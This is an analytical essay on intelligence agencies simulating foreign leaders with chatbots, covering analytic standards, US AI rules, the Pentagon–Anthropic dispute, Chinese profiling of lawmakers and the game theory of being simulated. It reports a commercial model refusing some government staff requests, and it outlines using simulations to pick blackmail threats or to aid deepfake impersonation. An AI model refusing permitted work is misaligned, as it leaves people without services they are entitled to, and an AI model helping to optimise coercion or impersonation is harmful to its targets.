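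**Uncertainty.** Under Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. The simulated Verin's flat statement does not correspond to any level on this scale. Circular confirmation, in this case counting the one report three times, would turn "likely" into "almost certain". Analysts must also distinguish an event's likelihood from their confidence in the evidence, and may not state both in one sentence.

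Analysts have to distinguish intelligence from assumptions and from their own conclusions. A quotation from a president would normally be intelligence, but this one is not, because a model generated it. The words about not being forced may not match any document, in which case they are the model's guess.

The directive requires analysts to consider other plausible explanations, particularly when a judgment is very uncertain. Verin may have made the promise only to keep her finance minister quiet until the election, or she may plan to stall until her neighbour withdraws the offer. A single reply gives one explanation, and asking the same model for others may produce only variations on it. Pfaff recommends using several models as well as human judgment.

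If the chatbot shaped a judgment, the analyst should describe it as a method, because Directive 203 requires assessments to identify methods as well as sources. The sourcing directive also requires an agency to keep a record of any chat transcript an analyst cites, normally for at least a year. That rule was presumably meant for conversations between people, but it would suit chatbots well. Pfaff would also have the analyst state what the AI contributed and which prompts the analyst used.

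### Turning the reply into a hypothesis

The simulated Verin's reply still contains a useful idea. If the president wants to sign without appearing to give in, she should already be making preparations, some of them visible. The analyst can write this as a hypothesis: "Verin intends to sign the treaty between the election and 31 December." The analyst can then list signs that would be more likely to appear if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

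The table starts from the 75 percent that the secret report justified. The two middle columns show the analyst's own estimates of how often each sign would appear. These estimates are invented for illustration.

| Sign to look for by the end of November | If she intends to sign | If she doesn't | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She appoints a water minister who supports the treaty | 60% | 20% | 90% | 60% |
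| Parliament reserves time in December to ratify it | 50% | 5% | 97% | 61% |
| She repeats that she will never sign under threat | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| The chatbot again answers "after the election" | 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% |

For the new minister, the analyst multiplies odds of 3:1 by 60 ÷ 20, which gives 9:1, or 90 percent. If Verin appoints an opponent or nobody, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 80, and the estimate falls to 60 percent. Her public vow doesn't change the estimate, although it is the most quotable evidence in the file, because she would make it during a campaign either way. The analyst shouldn't simply multiply the results for the minister and the parliamentary calendar, because both may follow from one political bargain.

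The appointment raises the estimate to 90 percent, as counting the chatbot's reply did. But Verin actually made the appointment, and other analysts can confirm it.

The analyst can now request information instead of continuing the conversation. Officers abroad could find out who is on the shortlist for water minister, and diplomats could ask members of parliament about the December calendar. The reply's condition about not being forced also suggests asking whether the neighbour has quietly offered to drop its threats first.

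Until the answers arrive, the assessment could read: "Verin is likely to sign the river treaty by the end of December. Our confidence is low because the judgment depends on one source with indirect access." It would then list the alternatives and the signs that would change the judgment, but it would not include Verin's simulated words.

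## Which rules, suppliers and overseers govern the tool

No published US rule stops the CIA from simulating a foreign leader. Most rules that apply to a leader chatbot either protect Americans whose names appear in its source material or set general conditions for using AI in intelligence work. President Donald Trump rescinded some of those conditions in June 2026. The agency also depends on companies for its models, and a court fight between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic is testing how far a supplier can limit what the government does with its models.

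### The rules in force in December 2026

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, is the basic charter of the US intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. A foreign president's plans for a neighbouring country fit that definition, so studying foreign leaders is part of the CIA's job. The order's privacy protections cover "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, and certain American companies and associations. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

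US rules give foreign leaders very little protection. A 2022 executive order gave foreigners some privacy safeguards against electronic surveillance, but it also listed understanding a foreign government's intentions as a legitimate reason for that surveillance. The exceptions are leaders who are US persons. Mohamed Abdullahi Mohamed, who became president of Somalia in 2017, kept his US citizenship until 2019, so the Attorney General's procedures would have covered a simulation of him during those two years.

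The intelligence agencies also have their own AI directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated three days before Trump returned to office. Agencies may train or fine-tune models only on synthetic data or on data they obtained and used lawfully. They must audit their AI systems periodically, list each model in a shared registry and give staff a way to report misuse.

If a model could reveal secrets it has been exposed to, the directive requires the agency to classify the model's output by default as highly as the most secret of that data. A harmless remark by a simulated president could therefore be top secret if a developer had fine-tuned the model on a top-secret file. Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive, unless security prevents it. The directive mostly exempts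 free public AI tools that an agency hasn't modified, such as a free commercial chatbot that an analyst asks to play Xi Jinping.

President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), had a companion framework that listed banned uses and "high-impact" uses, which required extra testing and human oversight. Relying on AI alone to produce finished intelligence was a high-impact use, and agencies could not circulate such analysis without warning readers. The framework also banned inferring a person's emotional state from data about them without a lawful and justified reason. Asking a simulated Vladimir Putin whether he felt humiliated might have come under that ban, though the CIA would presumably have argued that foreign intelligence was a justified reason.

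Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The framework was the most obvious piece of that guidance, so its bans have almost certainly lapsed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) accused Biden's memorandum of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single suppliers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's replacement tells agencies little about how to protect Americans' rights.

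The objection is fair, judging by the public text. Trump prohibited censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance in general terms and left the details to a governance policy due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials met that deadline. A classified annex was due at the same time, so some of the current rules may be secret. Trump didn't define "ideological bias". He presumably meant a slant in a model's own answers, since an accurate simulation of Xi has to express committed communist views.

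Directive 505 is probably still in force after the change, because it rests on statutes and Executive Order 12333 and Trump did not name it. But it requires agencies to take their use restrictions and minimum risk practices from NSM-25 and the framework. Trump told agencies to align their own policies with the new memorandum once the further guidance came out.

Congress has written some requirements into law, so a president can't rescind them by memorandum. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, they include policies on testing, audit records and the use of outside companies' models, and a chief AI officer in each intelligence agency.

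| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a leader chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333 | In force | Allows intelligence on foreign leaders; restricts handling of US persons' information |
| Directive 505 | Probably in force, with gaps where it relies on NSM-25 | Requires audits, registration, classification and labelling |
| NSM-25 and its framework | Rescinded in June 2026 | Formerly required a warning on analysis based only on AI |
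| NSPM-11 | In force; detailed policy was due in September | Requires testing and limits suppliers' control |
| Title 50, §3334m | In force | Requires policies on testing and outside models |

### When Americans appear in the source material

Foreign leaders talk to and about Americans, so the CIA can pick up information about US persons while listening to those leaders. Suppose its file on Ana Verin, the invented president of Orvia, includes an intercepted call in which she tells her finance minister that a certain US senator has promised to back the river treaty. Under Executive Order 12333, agencies may collect, keep and share such information about US persons for approved purposes, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance*, a summary of the intelligence community's 2024 guidance on AI models. In written reports, agencies commonly replace the person's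 name with a phrase such as "a US senator" unless the reader needs to know the name.

A chatbot could undo that precaution. If it retrieves the original transcript, the simulated Verin may name the senator to an analyst who has no need to know. Even with only the disguised version, the model might identify the senator from a detail such as a committee assignment. It could also invent a connection. If an analyst asks the simulated Verin about her friends in Washington, it may name a senator who has never met her, and the agency would then have a false statement about an American in its records.

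Directive 505 calls for special guidance whenever information about US persons goes into an AI system or may come out of it. The Attorney General's procedures prevail in any conflict. Trump's memorandum mentions privacy only for "American citizens", a narrower group than US persons, but it doesn't change the executive order's definition of US persons.

Developers could reduce the risk by disguising Americans' names before documents enter the store and checking replies for any that remain. They would also need to log questions such as "What does Verin think of this senator?", which seems to be about Verin but makes the system search secret files for information about an American.

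### What the CIA depends on its suppliers for

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. The CIA has not named the model behind its leader chatbots, but if it is a commercial one, the supplier decides how to train it, when to replace it and what the contract allows.

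A model's training can lead it to refuse an agency's requests even when the supplier and the agency agree. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A commercial model simulating a dictator could likewise refuse to make threats.

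Replacing a model is a subtler problem, because different models play the same leader differently. If the simulated Verin becomes more aggressive between March and September, an analyst needs to know whether the developers added new evidence about her or installed a new model. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. He was thinking of soldiers in combat, but the ban on unannounced changes would help analysts at least as much.

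The government's export controls can also cut off its own access to AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that the company disabled both models for all customers. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

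By April 2026 the CIA had announced a new acquisition framework to help it integrate technology, Defense One reported. The agency's technology chief had shown The New York Times a six-foot chart of approvals, which suggests why it wanted a new framework. In an April speech, deputy director Michael Ellis warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit the agency's AI work and said the CIA would not let private companies dictate how and when it lawfully uses their technologies. Trump's memorandum then gave the intelligence agencies until early October to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the newest models from several suppliers.

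Having several suppliers would let the CIA run the same simulated leader on two models and see where the results differ. The CIA would also have to test each model separately, since test results for one don't carry over to another. An agency that adopts every new model as soon as it comes out may never use one long enough to learn how accurate its predictions are.

### The Anthropic dispute

Ellis did not name Anthropic, but he spoke six weeks after Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the background, which is mostly undisputed. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal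 autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that current AI is not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved. He also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

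Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the armed forces must have access for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also objected that one exemption Anthropic had offered would require officials to call the company in real time for permission. The serious principle behind this position is that voters can remove the officials who decide what the military may do, but have no say over a contractor's terms of service.

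Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they disagree about whether it could also treat Anthropic as a threat. Trump's government-wide order of 27 February 2026 gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The Pentagon formally applied the label in March, using two laws.

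The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the company cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and noted that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

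On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim that it was retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important military operations fail.

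On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision leaves US businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

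The administration has also sent mixed signals. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", Michael insisted in September that the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one of the two laws, while the CIA appears free to buy from it. That may change, because Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year.

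The reported dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not leader simulation. Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, and Amodei listed "modeling and simulation" among national security agencies' uses of Claude. Neither of the two limits would stop the CIA from building a chatbot of Xi. There is no public evidence that the CIA's leader chatbots ever ran on Claude. If they did, Trump's order would have forced the agency to rebuild them on another model.

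### Who can check the tool

The House and Senate intelligence committees are the CIA's most powerful outside overseers. By law, the agency must keep them "fully and currently informed" of its activities, and they can question officials in closed session and attach conditions to its budget. The CIA's inspector general can audit the tool and see the classified files behind it. The director can block such an audit to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the committees. The agency's chief AI officer oversees its AI systems, and audits under Directive 505 must cover performance as well as compliance.

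Political attention has so far gone to broader issues. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Overseers of a leader chatbot could start with more ordinary questions that expose no source, such as how many finished assessments have relied on it, how often its replies name Americans, when the agency last changed the underlying model, and whether it improves analysts' predictions.

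The CIA could answer that last question with a sealed record of predictions. None of the published rules described here specifically requires one, but it would suit the performance audits that Directive 505 already demands. It could work like this:

1. An official who does not work on the chatbot writes questions with deadlines and clear outcomes, such as "Will Verin sign the river treaty by 31 December?"
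2. An analyst records a probability, questions the simulated leader, and records a second probability.
3. The agency seals both forecasts and gives the inspector general proof of what they were.
4. After the deadline, the inspector general opens the record and scores it.
5. The committees receive only the average scores.

For the proof, the agency can use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters:

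fingerprint = *H*(forecasts, random number)

Changing even one digit of the forecasts produces a different fingerprint, so nobody can secretly improve them later. The fingerprint also does not reveal the forecasts. There are so few possible forecasts that, without the random number, anyone who knew the question could calculate the fingerprint for every pair of percentages and see which one matched.

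A fingerprint proves that nobody altered a record, but the agency could still seal ten versions of a record and open only the best. The inspector general should therefore number the questions in advance and insist on opening every record. The questions should stay secret, because a list would show which leaders and decisions worry the CIA.

The committees would also need patience. Suppose analysts' average Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.20 before they use the chatbot and 0.18 afterwards. That is a 10 percent improvement, but the change will vary a lot from question to question. If its standard deviation is 0.2, the standard error after 100 independent questions is

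0.2 ÷ √100 = 0.02

which is as large as the improvement itself. After 400 questions it falls to 0.01, and the improvement is then unlikely to be chance. To reach that number, the inspector general would have to combine many leaders and include smaller decisions, such as cabinet appointments and summit invitations. Pooling the results would also protect sources, because an average over dozens of countries says almost nothing about any one of them.

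Some predictions will change the events they describe. If a chatbot leads analysts to forecast that Orvia's neighbour will attack, and a warning from Washington then deters the attack, the forecast will look like a mistake. The inspector general could score such cases separately if officials flag them before the deadline. If officials could flag cases afterwards, they might explain away every failed prediction of an attack by saying a warning had deterred it.

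## Simulations of American politicians, and how leaders may respond to being simulated

Members of Congress publish far more about themselves than most of the leaders the CIA studies, so a foreign government could simulate them without much spying. Leaked documents suggest that a Chinese company has collected data on many members. In July 2026, a congresswoman claimed that China has simulations of members of Congress, but she offered no evidence, and the data collection doesn't show that such simulations exist.

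### The GoLaxy files

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and analyses public opinion for Chinese businesses and government bodies. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, and their university later published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

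The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the leak apparently came from an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dates that do appear are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so the documents are poor evidence of what GoLaxy can do now.

In one document, GoLaxy claimed to have built virtual profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, including Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs. All the members listed were Republicans, though the Times thought the company had probably collected data on Democrats too. GoLaxy also tracked more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump.

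The documents don't show how detailed the profiles of politicians are or what GoLaxy does with them. Some later accounts are more definite. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* (2025) calls the profiles "psychological profiles", and Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) describes all 117 members as "sitting". A profile could be an assessment of a politician's character or just a collection of posts. Posts are the more likely source material, because the company gathered millions of them from X and thousands from Facebook to build profiles of individuals.

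Judging by the rest of the archive, the profiles might be for targeted propaganda. GoLaxy's main product in the documents is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which the company said could follow political debates, pick out individual targets and write replies to them. It also designed fake online people, called personas, to suit particular targets. For example, if a congressional aide often posted about farm prices, a persona could pose as a retired farmer and start a conversation. But former US officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running such operations in the United States. US agencies had watched the company for such activity during the 2024 election, as Barnes reported in *U.S. is increasingly exposed to Chinese election threats, lawmakers say*.

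GoLaxy denied building any "bot network or psychological profiling tour", presumably meaning "tool". It said that its products relied mainly on open-source data, that it did not specially collect data on US officials, and that it was a purely independent business. The last claim is hard to believe, because the company began deleting references to its national security work from its website after the Times asked for comment, and former US officials said American spy agencies had confirmed its work for Chinese intelligence. The claim about open-source data may well be true, since politicians' public posts would be enough for a basic profile.

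GoLaxy may also overstate its own abilities. During China's Covid lockdowns it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's policies, apparently with little effect. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese industry that monitors and manipulates public opinion, Ohlberg (2026) found signs in the documents that the company was short of money and had trouble creating fake people on platforms such as Facebook. Systems that run without human operators still seemed to be mostly in testing.

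### Chinese work on prediction

GoLaxy is one of many such companies. Ohlberg describes another, TRS, which specialises in predicting election results and lists China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, among its customers. But election forecasting is about predicting large groups, so a company could be good at it and still be unable to predict one senator.

Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the Chinese internet censorship system, has done work closer to the CIA's aim. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines leaked minutes and progress reports from the company's research teams. The researchers wanted language models to combine people's locations, contacts and browsing records, and to predict the next actions of individuals deemed "harmful". In 2024 they discussed a shortage of advanced chips and shifted towards simpler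 methods based on fixed stores of facts. Benson and Goldstein say the system's accuracy is unclear and may be lower than its designers hope.

Geedge was trying to predict the behaviour of ordinary citizens, whose phones and internet traffic a government can monitor all day. China has no such access to most foreign leaders, so a method that works on its citizens might not work on them. The GoLaxy files show an interest in foreign politicians outside the United States. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab concluded that GoLaxy had designed its system partly to watch Taiwanese politicians. A government can use what it learns from watching a politician to build a simulation, but it can also use that information in many other ways.

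### Cammack's claim

In July 2026 Kat Cammack, a Republican representative from Florida, told a conference organised by the newspaper The Hill that China had digital twins of every member of Congress. Garely points out that Cammack offered no evidence. A user of the news forum Drudge Retort quoted The Hill's report, in which Cammack said the Chinese government "has already deployed digital twins" and has been "using the data that they've harvested" (C0RI0LANUS, *GOP Rep*, 2026).

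Cammack may have been thinking of files like GoLaxy's, given the mention of harvested data. If so, the files fall well short of the claim. Congress has 535 voting members, so 117 profiles would cover at most 22 percent of them. The actual share would be lower because some of the 117 had already left Congress.

Garely argues that China could easily build the twins, whether or not it has. That is right, because American researchers built a digital twin of Congress with a small open model and public tweets. But their system predicted votes about as well as party membership did, so Beijing might not learn much more from a copy of it than from knowing each member's party. An intelligence service with intercepted calls or hacked email could do better, but Cammack did not say that China had used either.

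### Profiles, simulations and deepfakes

The debate about China mixes up four different things.

| Tool | What it does | Who sees the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored profile | Records facts and judgments about a real person | The analyst or operator | GoLaxy's files on members of Congress |
| Predictive simulation | Generates what a real person might say or do | The analyst | The CIA's leader chatbots |
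| Invented persona | Poses as somebody who doesn't exist | The target | GoLaxy's fake social media users |
| Deepfake | Imitates a real person's face or voice | The victim | A fake Ukrainian foreign minister |

GoLaxy's invented personas are designed to appeal to the target rather than to copy a politician, so The Record's name for them, "digital doubles", is misleading.

In 2024, someone used a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently been Ukraine's foreign minister, to try to get sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons from Senator Ben Cardin. People briefed on the FBI's investigation told reporters that the Russian government could be responsible, according to The Cipher Brief. The operators needed a face and voice that would convince Cardin for the length of a call, but they didn't need to predict anything Kuleba would do.

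A leader chatbot could make such a call more dangerous. The person behind a deepfake has to answer unexpected questions as the minister would, and a chatbot built from the minister's record could suggest the replies. An agency that builds such a chatbot to understand a leader has also built part of a tool for impersonating that leader.

### What it costs a leader to hide

In *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in May 2024, Gerald McMahon considered how leaders would react to being simulated. He imagined officials practising on avatars of their counterparts. He thought the technology might be far off, though the CIA was already building its leader chatbots.

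McMahon expects leaders to restrict the information available about them, add misleading material, and choose strategies that no opponent would foresee, even if those strategies cause short-term losses in trade or war.

If Ana Verin, the invented president of Orvia, stops talking about the river treaty, the other side has nothing new to add to its simulation. But her speeches also give voters a reason to re-elect her and show her neighbour which demands she will never accept. Keeping quiet in private does even more harm. If she hides her December plan from the finance minister, nobody can budget for it or point out its flaws. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian commanders kept the plan from many of the soldiers who would carry it out, and many units were badly unprepared.

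A leader who goes silent also leaves his old record in place. Dyson and Parent had more than a million of Vladimir Putin's words to analyse, and a simulation would keep answering from that material just as fluently if he stopped speaking. Silence therefore protects a leader whose views have changed much better than one who still thinks what he thought ten years ago.

Leaders can more easily hold sensitive conversations in private than stop having them. In July 2026, members of Congress played a war game against Red Kraken, an AI agent that stood in for Beijing. The organisers asked reporters to leave so that participants could speak candidly, according to a Nextgov report in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving US forces would deter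 China or make the crisis worse. A record of each member's choices would probably be more useful to China for simulating that member than years of their tweets.

Planting false material is more ambitious. The secret report of Verin's promise raised the analyst's estimate from 50 to 75 percent because it was three times as likely to arrive if she meant to sign, say 60 percent against 20. Now suppose that when Verin doesn't mean to sign, she plants a false report in half of the cases where none would have arrived otherwise. The 20 percent becomes

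0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

and the report is now equally likely either way. An analyst who knows about the trick should return to 50 percent, but one who doesn't will stay at 75. The simulated Verin would probably repeat the promise in both cases, because it is in the documents.

Such deception hurts the leader later, because a private assurance from Verin won't persuade Washington even when she is sincere. A false public statement can also mislead her own ministers and anger her supporters, and she can't be sure it will fool the simulation. McMahon suggests that leaders might use AI agents to design their deceptions, and Verin's staff could test theirs on a simulation of her. But the CIA's version may use a different model and different documents, so a lie that changes one simulation's answer may not change the other's.

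### When it pays to be unpredictable

Suppose Verin has one brigade and two places to guard, a dam worth 3 to Orvia and a bridge worth 1. Her neighbour can raid one of them. Orvia loses the value of the raided place unless the brigade is there. The table gives Orvia's losses, which are the neighbour's gains.

| | Neighbour raids the dam | Neighbour raids the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Verin guards the dam | 0 | 1 |
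| Verin guards the bridge | 3 | 0 |

If Verin always guards the dam, a neighbour who can predict this raids the bridge and she loses 1. Suppose instead that she guards the dam with probability *p*. She then loses 3(1 − *p*) on average if the neighbour raids the dam and *p* if it raids the bridge. The neighbour will choose the target with the larger expected gain, so she does best by making the two equal:

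3(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 3/4

Her average loss falls to 0.75 whichever target the neighbour chooses. If she decides with dice or some other real source of chance, even a perfect simulation of her reasoning could show only that she guards the dam three times in four, not where the brigade is tonight. People who try to choose randomly in their heads tend to fall into patterns that a good simulation might capture.

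Choosing at random helps only if the odds are right. If Verin decides by tossing a coin, the neighbour raids the dam every time and she loses 1.5 on average, which is worse than being completely predictable. A president who acts erratically to confuse foreign analysts could easily make the same mistake.

Unpredictability is also dangerous when a leader is trying to deter an attack. Suppose the neighbour could seize the dam, gaining 3 if Verin doesn't retaliate and losing 6 if she does. If the probability of retaliation is *r*, the neighbour's expected gain is

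3(1 − *r*) − 6*r* = 3 − 9*r*

The neighbour expects to gain from attacking whenever *r* is below one third. If Verin is certain to retaliate, the neighbour does not attack. If she is unpredictable and retaliates only one time in four, it expects to gain 0.75 and attacks. She should therefore hide the brigade's position but make her response to an attack as predictable as she can.

Richard Nixon tried to use unpredictability as a threat. In October 1969 he put US nuclear forces on alert, hoping Moscow would think him reckless enough to do anything over Vietnam and would press North Vietnam to settle, but the war went on for years. A leader who seems capable of anything also worries allies, who need to predict his actions as much as his enemies do.

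### Whether simulations would make relations steadier

McMahon thinks simulations could help governments understand each other and make international relations steadier, or they could lead leaders who fear being predicted by their opponents to behave in stranger and riskier ways to regain the element of surprise.

Accurate simulations could prevent some wars. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 without expecting Britain to send a fleet to take them back, and an accurate simulation of Margaret Thatcher might have warned them. In the dam example, suppose there is a 90% chance that Verin would retaliate, but her neighbour thinks the chance is only 20%. The neighbour expects to gain 1.2 from attacking, so it attacks. A good simulation would show the neighbour that attacking is a serious mistake.

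But suppose Verin would retaliate only one time in ten, and her neighbour, lacking good information, puts the chance at one in two. The neighbour expects to lose 1.5 by attacking, so it holds back. An accurate simulation would correct its estimate, and it would attack. Better understanding makes relations steadier only if governments underestimate each other's resolve more often than they overestimate it.

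Mutual simulation is also harder than simulating an opponent who doesn't know about it. Once Verin suspects that her neighbour is simulating her, an accurate simulation has to include that suspicion, and her own simulation of the neighbour has to include what the neighbour expects of her. McMahon adds that leaders may start taking strategies from AI systems whose plans human analysts can't follow. A simulation based on Verin's character would then miss an important influence on her decisions. Her neighbour might predict her more accurately by finding out which AI model her staff use and asking it the same questions.

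The pessimistic version depends on fewer conditions. Simulations will make relations steadier only if they are accurate, which published tests give little reason to expect. But leaders will hide more as soon as they believe that someone is simulating them, even if the simulation is poor. CIA officials themselves told a newspaper about the tool, so any president can now assume that the agency is simulating him.

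Still, leaders have long known that foreign agencies tap their phones and study their characters, and they already conceal their most important plans. Extra secrecy also loses them votes, advice and trust. For now, the most likely result is slightly more secrecy and little gain in understanding. That could change if a simulation became known for exposing a major secret plan.

### When both sides trust simulations that are wrong

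The most dangerous case may be when both governments believe their simulations and both simulations are wrong. Suppose Orvia and its neighbour are in a dispute over fishing rights, and each can press its claim or hold back. A side that holds back gains and loses nothing. A side that presses gains 2 if the other holds back, but loses 4 if the other also presses, because the two then clash.

Each side's simulation puts the chance that the other will stand firm at 30 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent.

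| Chance that the other side stands firm | Expected result of pressing |
|---|---|
| 30% (simulation) | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = +0.2 |
| 50% (a guess without the simulation) | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 |
| 80% (true) | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.8 |

Both sides press, and each considers this a reasonable risk. If they had no simulation and had honestly guessed 50 percent, both would have held back.

This requires both simulations to be wrong in the same direction, which is quite possible. For example, the simulated Russia in Wolfe's Arctic game seemed too measured to the specialists. If that restraint comes from how companies train language models, two rival governments using separate models could each get a simulated opponent that is too mild.

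Errors in the other direction aren't always safer. If both simulations exaggerate how firm the other side is, both governments hold back from the fishing dispute and nobody gets hurt. But if striking first brings a large advantage, a simulation that wrongly shows the other side about to attack gives a government a reason to attack first. Payne's games suggest that deadlines can push a restrained model towards nuclear threats, so a government could get a falsely alarming answer when it has the least time to check it.

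Talking to the other side is the obvious way to catch such mistakes. A diplomat who meets Verin can learn that she is angrier, or more flexible, than in the simulation. But ministers who trust the simulation have less reason to arrange the meeting, especially if it would look like weakness.

### Choosing a threat

Simulations could also help an agency manipulate a leader. Garely describes officials who, before meeting a politician, use a simulation to test whether he responds better to flattery or pressure. Garely argues that the same approach could "industrialize blackmail". An intelligence service that already had a politician's secrets could test which threat of disclosure worked best and how his family, donors and voters would react. It could also test a fabricated statement on a simulated politician before releasing it, and prepare for the likely denial.

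One argument is that this differs from ordinary prediction only in its purpose. If *a* stands for what the other side does, such as offering money or threatening to reveal a secret, then both uses rely on the same quantity:

- prediction: estimate P(Verin signs | *a*) for an action *a* that someone expects
- manipulation: find the action *a* that makes P(Verin signs | *a*) as large as possible

The argument is strong. In its profiles for Camp David, the CIA advised Jimmy Carter to appeal to Anwar Sadat's long-range goals, which was a way of choosing *a*. Most people would call that good diplomacy. Carter could have used the same kind of profile to threaten to expose Sadat's private life, and the moral difference would lie in how he used it.

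But a simulation must be more accurate to find the best threat than to estimate the effect of a single one. Suppose an agency tests 100 threats, each of which would actually work 20 percent of the time, and the simulation's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking threat will, on average, appear to work about 45 percent of the time, because the search selects the estimate with the largest upward error. Park and colleagues also found that simulated people overreact to changes in a question, so all 100 estimates would probably be too high even before the search.

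The consequences of a mistake are different too. Garely writes that a political twin needs to give its operator only a slight advantage. That is true of actions an operator can easily repeat thousands of times, such as posts from fake accounts, because small improvements add up. Blackmail usually offers only one attempt. If the simulated Verin gives in but the real one calls a press conference, the agency has exposed its operation, probably lost its source and made the treaty harder to sign.

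Nothing reported about the CIA's tool suggests that analysts use it to choose which threats to make. The agency's overseers could check for such use by searching the query logs for a long series of questions about one leader that differ only in the threat. But a counter-intelligence officer might ask the same questions to warn a friendly leader about how a hostile service could apply pressure, so the overseers would also have to find out what the officer did with the answers.
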